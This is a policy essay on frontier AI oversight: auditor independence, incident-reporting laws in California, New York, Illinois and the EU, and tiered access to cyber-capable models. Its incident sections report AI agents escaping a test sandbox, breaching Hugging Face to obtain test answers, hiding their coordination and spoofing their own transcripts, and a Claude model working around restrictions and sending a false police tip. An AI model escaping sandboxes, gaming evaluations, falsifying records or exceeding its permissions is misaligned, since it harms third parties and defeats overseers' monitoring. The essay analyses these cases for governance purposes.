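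Under pooled fees, developers still bear the cost, but no auditor depends on a particular developer for payment. If each of the six companies in the White House accord had a $1 million audit every year, the pool would need only $6 million a year. Setting the fee is harder, because a pool that paid too little would encourage auditors to skip work again. The Gujarat pool paid nearly twice the usual price. Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers, large customers and regulators as possible payers, but they recommend no particular model because there is little evidence. They think insurers are promising because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, though, so it has less reason to pay for finding catastrophic risks.

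Cooling-off periods would stop people from moving directly between a developer and its auditor. An auditor who hopes for a job with the developer has much the same reason to be lenient as one who hopes for another contract. But in a field of a few hundred people, a two-year ban on all moves between developers and auditors would exclude many of those who know how a developer works. A narrower rule that only stopped people from auditing a recent employer or joining a recent client would provide most of the benefit and exclude fewer of them.

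Accreditation would let an outside body check that auditors are competent, and Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with specialist endorsements. The process takes time and could favour established firms over newcomers with better methods. Accreditation is also weak on its own. Every auditor in Gujarat had a certificate, and many still reported false readings. A certificate helps most when a lenient auditor could realistically lose it, which requires somebody to check the auditor's work.

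An inspector of auditors would do that job. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modeled on the PCAOB, which could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The PCAOB's budget for 2027 is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), but it oversees the auditors of thousands of companies. An AI version with 20 staff at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, which is as much as the six audits in the example above but very little compared with what frontier developers spend.

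An inspector can also become more lenient when its leadership or politics change. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. In June 2026 it proposed to rescind the rule, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

### The auditors due in Illinois and under the accord

Illinois bans financial interests between a developer and its auditor, so the auditor cannot own shares in the developer, for example. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the ban does not remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer in the hope of winning next year's contract. It would also be difficult for others to repeat the auditor's checks, because even state officials may receive only a redacted report.

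NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts that technology trade groups called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods. The centre replies that the law will create demand for auditors. That demand seems likely to produce more auditors but not independent ones, because a new firm competing for its first clients has a particularly strong reason to please them. The centre also suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Such guidance could recommend three-year appointments that the developer can't cancel or renew. Auditors would then have much less to gain from leniency, because the developer couldn't dismiss them for a critical report, and no central fund would be needed.

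The White House accord leaves even more to the companies. Each of the six is to hire its own auditor by 31 December, and no appointments seem to have become public by early December. The companies' boards are to review the auditors' reports independently, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Board review offers some protection against managers hiding a bad report, but directors also have reason to avoid a scandal or a delayed launch.

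The signatories could borrow two rules from American company law before the deadline. At listed companies, a committee of independent directors hires the financial auditor, so the executives being audited don't make the choice. A listed company must also tell investors within four business days if its auditor resigns or is dismissed, and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. If the six companies promised to do the same for their safety auditors, they could still replace a critical one, but they would have to disclose it publicly.

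## Incident reporting: what must be reported, to whom and how fast

Governments and access providers depend largely on developers to tell them what goes wrong between audits. In July 2025 only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws.

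### From an alert to a breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, and turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

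OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to the agents, which were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call let the test continue.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, 19 days after that alert. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but there was no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

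The staff on call in June noticed the problem but misjudged it. An engineer deciding whether to continue a test is badly placed to judge whether the law requires a report, so OpenAI's later plan to centralise its incident response makes sense.

### What counts as an incident

The three state laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena say they define identically. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

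- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.
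- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

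The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning products built for particular uses. Legislators wrote the definition before they added rules for general-purpose models, and they never adapted it to the models on which these products are built. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. The table compares the four laws.

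| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Reportable event | The four kinds above | The same four | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental-rights law. Guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches |
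| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
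| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary | Public-records law protects trade secrets | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary by 2029 | Secrecy rules bind officials, who may share with countries that have confidentiality agreements |
| Near misses | Only if the deception category applies | Only if the deception category applies | Only if the deception category applies | Unclear |
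| Models used only inside the company | Covered if trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Covered; the report must mention internal use | Covered if trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Uncertain unless a model on the EU market is also involved |

The deadlines differ in length and in when the clock starts. The memo accompanying the New York governor's signing of the RAISE Act described 72 hours from the developer's "determination" that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly instead starts the clock when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If engineers have good evidence on 1 March and the company's lawyers reach a conclusion on 15 March, the report is due on 18 March counting from the determination. Under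 the Illinois wording it is due on 4 March, however long the lawyers take.

New York can clarify such points without a new law, because the office that receives the reports has the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all of its requirements. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but the public did not know whether they had tried to hide this. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially increased catastrophic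 risk, since the breach did limited damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

Later evidence strengthens the case for a duty to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, states that about 1,200 agents were involved, that 700 took part in the attack, and that some successfully spoofed their own transcripts. If OpenAI used those transcripts for monitoring, this looks much like deceiving the developer. Agents that escape, attack a third party's servers and falsify their records are also fair evidence of a higher risk of unsupervised cyberattacks.

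California could make that argument, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise that it would fail. They could also argue that SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Public data do not show whether the unreleased model passed that threshold.

In Europe, the difficulty was that the Act refers to "property", which LawAI explains seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines do cover the breach, because they include serious cybersecurity breaches. One of their examples is "(self-)exfiltration", a model copying out its own weights, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording, but neither document binds a court.

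It was also unclear whether the Act covered the models at all, since it applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, went on sale on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act, including the unreleased model's part in it.

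OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. The Commission could not yet have fined it for not reporting, so this is some evidence that the guidelines and the Code influence a company that has signed up to them. But OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The European duty therefore seems to leave a company considerable room to decide which incidents are serious.

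### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

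In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

On the published facts, the tip triggered no duty under any of the four laws. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. The tip caused no death or injury, and it deceived the police, while SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. Haiku is also Anthropic's line of small models, so it may fall below the compute threshold. In Europe, a false tip is neither serious harm to property nor a cybersecurity breach. Some of the other cases come closer to triggering a duty, because getting around a website's restriction can be a breach, but a breach with minimal impact would be hard to call serious.

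Even a broader definition would have shortened only part of the delay, because SB 53 counts its 15 days from discovery. A developer that takes two months to notice an event can still report it on time. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, which would at least make it risky for them to avoid looking for incidents.

The police had another reason to complain, because neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act requires a developer to notify an organisation affected by its model. SB 53 does require developers to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident puts lives at risk. A false tip in a murder case might conceivably put somebody in danger, but the rule would not cover it unless it was also a critical safety incident.

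### The cost of an unsettled definition

Congress has also had trouble setting reporting rules for ordinary cyberattacks. In March 2022 it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents the act covers, and the duty to report cannot begin until the agency's final rule takes effect.

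CISA's April 2024 proposal would have covered an estimated 316,000 organisations. Companies objected that its definition of a "substantial" incident was too broad and that they already owed similar reports to other regulators. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and moved the target to May 2026, more than four years after the act. During that time, the act did not require hospitals or power companies to report even major attacks.

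California avoided this by putting the definition in the statute, and CalMatters (2025) reported that the law would start on 1 January, three months after the governor signed it. But the legislature has to amend the statute to correct a mistake in the definition. LawAI proposes listing observable events in the law and letting the Office of Emergency Services add to the list by regulation. A developer would report the theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its controls, an autonomous cyberattack or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not harm followed. It would also report near misses and anything else it considered material to public safety. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

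This would be much easier to apply than a test of increased catastrophic risk, because an engineer can tell that an agent has left its sandbox without estimating the chance of 50 deaths. But developers test thousands of agents, and many of these try to get past some restriction, so a literal rule about circumvention could produce so many reports that the few important ones are missed. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and would let companies combine and anonymise them. That seems sensible for minor circumventions, with individual reports for any agent that reaches somebody else's systems.

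California may change its law soon. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules after alarm over rogue AI incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting". But Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, notes that the change could take effect immediately only if legislators passed it in a special session, which Becerra would probably have to call.

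Access providers can set their own reporting requirements now. For example, a cloud company could write into its next contract that a developer must report, within 72 hours, any agent that accesses a network without permission.

### From first notice to a warning others can use

If near misses had been reportable within 72 hours, the alert of 27 June could have required OpenAI to file a report by 30 June, at least nine days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. An official in Sacramento would probably not have stopped the test because of a one-paragraph report, but having to write it might have brought the alert to the attention of someone more senior than the staff on call.

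Short deadlines can also interfere with containing an incident, because the people who understand it are the ones trying to contain it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the emergency is over. The EU's Code of Practice works roughly this way. A signatory must send a first report within two days for harm to critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

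The state laws require very little beyond the first notice. An SB 53 report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, lists the same items for New York. A California developer may amend its report if it learns more, but doesn't have to, and SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to demand a technical investigation.

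That information would not have explained the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect them, and whether there had been earlier signs. OpenAI voluntarily published a technical report on 26 August that disclosed the June alert, among other things. A less forthcoming company could have stopped at the short statement. LawAI wants California to be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and require developers to keep the evidence for five years.

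Other developers with the same weakness also need to hear about an incident. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers. An anonymised yearly summary would come too late to help a company using the software through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

Airlines learned this after a TWA airliner approaching Washington on 1 December 1974 descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

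### Why firms under-report

A company that conceals an incident may be hoping that nobody will find out. Let R be what it costs the company to report, including lawyers, bad publicity and awkward questions from customers. Suppose a concealed event surfaces with chance d, and then costs R plus a penalty P for having concealed it. A company that looks only at expected cost reports when

R ≤ d × (R + P)

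With R = 10, P = 40 and d = 0.15, the right-hand side is 7.5, which is less than R, so the company conceals. If the regulator halves R to 5, the right-hand side falls only to 6.75, which is more than R, so the company reports. If R stayed at 10, the regulator would have to raise P to about 57 or d to 0.2 to get the company to report.

The same calculation applies to the maximum penalties. With d at 0.15, SB 53's $1 million fine makes reporting worthwhile only if reporting costs the developer less than about $176,000. A week of bad press could cost a large developer far more. The €600 million maximum in the earlier European example would justify a reporting cost of up to €106 million.

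Doubt about what counts as reportable weakens the penalty further. Suppose the company whose reporting cost has fallen to 5 thinks there is only a 50% chance that a court would find the event reportable. The expected penalty drops from 40 to 20 and the right-hand side drops to 3.75, which is less than 5, so the company again conceals the event.

R also includes legal risk. LawAI sees a plausible but difficult argument that agents' intrusions violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, so a frank report could help a prosecutor. The Commission has tried to ease this fear by stating in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

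The calculation explains OpenAI's 2026 disclosure better than Anthropic's. The victim had already published by the time OpenAI spoke about Hugging Face, so d was close to 1. In Anthropic's case, the tip was in a police spam folder and could easily have gone unread. Some companies evidently think a reputation for candour is worth the embarrassment, at least when the damage is small. It would be unwise to expect the same candour about an incident that could end a product.

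### What aviation shows about leniency

After a 1974 crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the programme. Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send its Aviation Safety Reporting System around 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts may phone for details before they remove the names, and they send out alerts about hazards.

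Under the system, the FAA also will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an accidental violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. In the inequality, this lowers R for people who report and leaves P unchanged for those who don't. Lowering fines for everybody would be a mistake because it would also reduce P.

The number of reports is good evidence that people will describe their own errors on these terms. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from leniency, since confidentiality and a trusted recipient were introduced at about the same time. It also doesn't show how many crashes the reports have prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have improved too.

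AI companies also differ greatly from pilots in their incentives to report incidents. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in the next accident, and radar may reveal an error that the pilot doesn't report. A company's managers are less likely to be harmed by a hazard they ignore or to have an unreported error discovered.

Critics can reasonably object that leniency shelters negligence, since a developer could save money on its sandboxes, report each escape promptly and never pay for the damage. Aviation limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents from its waiver, and by denying the waiver to any pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Airlines must still report accidents to federal investigators, and the waiver doesn't stop victims from suing.

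With similar limits, a regulator could waive the fine for a developer's first accidental escape but not for repeated failures of the same kind. OpenAI's agents were involved in incidents at RubyGems in May, at the Australian portal in June and at Hugging Face in July. A waiver for the first might have led to a report to the AI Office in time to prevent the third, but by July the case for a waiver would have been weak.

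LawAI suggests a milder version for Europe, in which the AI Office would treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and would monitor them instead of punishing them. The Office could do this through guidance, though a promise in guidance is easier to withdraw than one in law, and company lawyers would advise accordingly. (A cloud company that cut off every developer who reported an incident would have the opposite effect, because it would raise R.)

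### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers raise d, the chance that a concealed event surfaces. In the example above, d was 0.15, and the company would report only if it was at least 0.2. Suppose ten employees know about the event, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that it surfaces rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.23, so the company reports. A small chance that any one person will talk can therefore change the company's decision if enough people know.

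Employees have strong reasons to stay quiet about an incident, including that it could reduce the value of their shares in the company. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious safety concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

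These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but a company may break no law by failing to report an event that falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident. An infrastructure engineer who wanted to tell the state about the June alert could therefore have been unprotected. LawAI argues that the law should protect disclosures about risks to public safety even when nobody has broken a rule, which would close this gap without requiring a better definition.

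LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on whistleblowing, also recommends a dedicated government hotline or office for AI disclosures. Companies would benefit too, because an employee with a secure official channel has less reason to take trade secrets to a journalist. SB 53 partly met this recommendation by opening the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline to AI staff. The people who answer it will need to know enough about AI to recognise that a report of agents communicating through an improvised message board might need follow-up.

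## Graded access to models for governments, trusted partners and the public

Tiered access is meant to prevent some incidents rather than report them afterwards. Different tiers can use the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos allows more of that work and is available only to vetted users.

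### How a developer sorts its users

Tiered access is most developed in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for the same things. An engineer may need a working program that exploits a software flaw to judge whether the flaw is serious, and a criminal may want the same program. The developer can't tell them apart from the wording of the request, so it has to check who the user is.

Vetting usually starts with an identity check. An individual who applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make a user traceable but give little evidence of whether the user is honest.

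The developer then asks how the applicant plans to use the model. An applicant can easily lie on a form, but under OpenAI's terms for business customers, a false answer is a material breach of contract. Evidence from third parties is harder to fake. Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's website, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

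Once a developer approves a user, it relaxes some safeguards and monitors how the model is used. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to check for misuse. Some customers are exempt and can use the model for their own security work with no data kept, which leaves much less to examine if something goes wrong. Some requests are prohibited for all users, including requests for help with extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

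### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic initially chose who could use Mythos Preview itself, in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

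The roughly 150 members that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each member had to meet security requirements before getting access.

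A single hospital would fall far short of that standard, but the company that writes its software might meet it. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such abilities, and it couldn't choose that many by invitation.

Anthropic has since opened two other routes. The first gives people the model's results without letting them instruct it. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. Security companies can build similar products on Mythos.

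The second route is the Cyber Verification Program, which has accepted applications for Mythos models since October. It has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack their own or their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for this tier.

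The conditions get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys are banned. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, and allows at most 75 users. Specialized Access allows at most 25. A customer that exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console automatically loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access for breaches of its policies, at any time and at its sole discretion.

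### OpenAI's version

OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak, though some documents still use the older name, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI says the programme has two tiers, which differ in the work they allow and in which models become more permissive.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Mythos and other recent models, with safeguards relaxed for defensive work |
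| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | The same models, with safeguards relaxed further |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | The same models, for the highest-risk techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Similar to Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals from some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
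| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Organisations | Fewer refusals from the newest models too, plus specialised cyber models |

A user with only Blue approval gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Even Red approval doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a separate application. Buying something from OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval for either tier.

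To get trusted cyber access from OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device whose login credential can't be copied. Those who don't comply return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Business customers accept a contract addendum that limits access to their own staff, for authorised defensive work, and requires them to tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect misuse. This contractual incident-reporting duty has a much broader trigger than California's law. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. A customer whose breach leads to a third-party claim must cover OpenAI's costs, without any cap. Unlike the contract for GPT-2's research partners, the addendum does not guarantee customers time to fix a breach.

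### The government goes first

Governments want access to a model before vetted users or the public get it. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* entry. Testing a model without safeguards indicates what someone could do with it after bypassing them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

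The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a formal process for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

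The government's 30 days of access come before the partners' head start, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. If a developer gave the government 30 days and its own partners another 60, the public would get the model 90 days after the government did.

An earlier draft of the order set a longer window of 90 days, but President Trump refused to sign it on 21 May after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a Politico account cited in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pushing for tighter restrictions, while Sacks favoured fewer. The signed version adopted much of the proposal for voluntary early access for the government, backed by a third group led by the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary.

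The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary only in form, because it sets up classified benchmarks and a review process that will outlast any one release. Ten days later, the government cut off foreign users, which gave developers another reason to volunteer.

Officials had until 1 August to write the detailed framework, and a White House official told Semafor that they had met the deadline. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the administration went through the framework in Washington on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*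 appeared on 10 September.

### A hospital and a freelancer

Suppose a software company announces a flaw in a program that stores patient records. A hospital's security team asks an AI model to show whether attackers could exploit the flaw on the hospital's system. A freelancer unknown in the industry makes the same request, hoping to earn a reward for reporting further flaws.

In 2024, Kembery and Reed proposed an access assessment matrix for deciding which groups of users should get which styles of access to a model. To fill it in, a developer tests what the model can do under each style and considers each group's aims, skill, time and resources. Kembery and Reed also want developers to commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking each style, and to be especially cautious about granting access they can't revoke.

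In this case, the developer could ask four questions. Can it confirm who is asking? Does that person have authority over the system? Would a safer form of access be enough? If the developer has misjudged the user, how soon would anyone notice, and could the developer undo the damage?

The hospital does better on authority, since it runs the system, and a colleague or manager might notice misuse. The freelancer can prove an identity just as well but needs the owner's permission to test anything, and only the developer is watching. A reasonable matrix might look like this:

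| Style of access | Hospital team | Unknown freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Public model with full safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Scan that returns flaws and repairs | Yes | Yes, for code the freelancer owns or may test |
| Help confirming that a flaw is real | Yes, after checks on the hospital | Yes, after an identity check and with monitoring |
| Help writing full exploits | Only for named, trained testers | No, until there is a record of responsible work |
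| Model weights | No | No |

The companies' actual rules produce much the same result. Both applicants could seek Defense Access from Anthropic or Daybreak Blue from OpenAI, which both cover confirming a flaw. To get Red Team Access, the hospital would need its own testing team, with evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. If it relies on outside testers, their firm has to apply.

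Freelancers can't apply for Red Team Access as individuals. A freelancer who set up a company could apply with a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, provided the credit was in the company's name. Otherwise the company would need to be at least a year old and have two certified testers, among other requirements, which rules out anyone working alone. But Anthropic lets individuals with Defense Access, the lower tier, look for flaws independently and report them, so they can use it to build the record that Red Team Access requires.

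If a hospital hires a freelancer to look for a flaw, Anthropic treats the work as external use and requires a separate approval for each service. The same freelancer could look for the flaw unpaid without that approval, subject to the programme's rules.

A well-known institution can be a riskier user than an individual. Criminals who have broken into a hospital's network may be able to use its approved account, whereas a freelancer with a hardware key may be quite hard to impersonate. Developers therefore need conditions on account security as well as on who the user is. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and some of those hospitals may find the security conditions harder to meet than the identity checks.

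### Whether a head start helps

The argument for tiered access is that it lets defenders use a new ability before attackers have it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. GLM-5.3, which is openly downloadable, showed strong abilities of the same kind about three months later, so defenders' lead was short.

Finding flaws early helps only if somebody repairs them. Anthropic identified the checking, disclosure and repair of flaws as the bottleneck, and in November DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) reported new research questioning whether the project was delivering on its promises. If partners found 10,000 serious flaws and software makers could repair 1,000 a month, half would remain open after five months. Doubling the repair rate would clear the list in that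 time, whereas giving the model to twice as many searchers would only lengthen it. Every hospital and bank would still have to install the new version.

This makes the head start weaker than the number of discoveries suggests, but the argument still holds. Repairing 5,000 flaws prevents attackers from using them on up-to-date systems. The weaker head start does suggest giving priority to the people who maintain software, and Anthropic moved in that direction in August with $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects.

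### Secret rules and refused applicants

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded, but it doesn't object to tiers as such. The federal framework does badly on all three questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Like an auditor, the government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or how officials choose trusted partners. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant. This probably helps criminals very little, because those who learn that a firm needs an accreditation would still have to get one.

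Refused applicants have little recourse in either system. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company once corrected an error in its verification process and removed access from the affected individuals, who had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that officials don't choose as a trusted partner can't sue under it.

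Even when vetting works well, most of the people it rejects may be honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are criminals, and the checks reject nine of them and 5 percent of the honest applicants. Of the roughly 59 people rejected, about 50 are honest.

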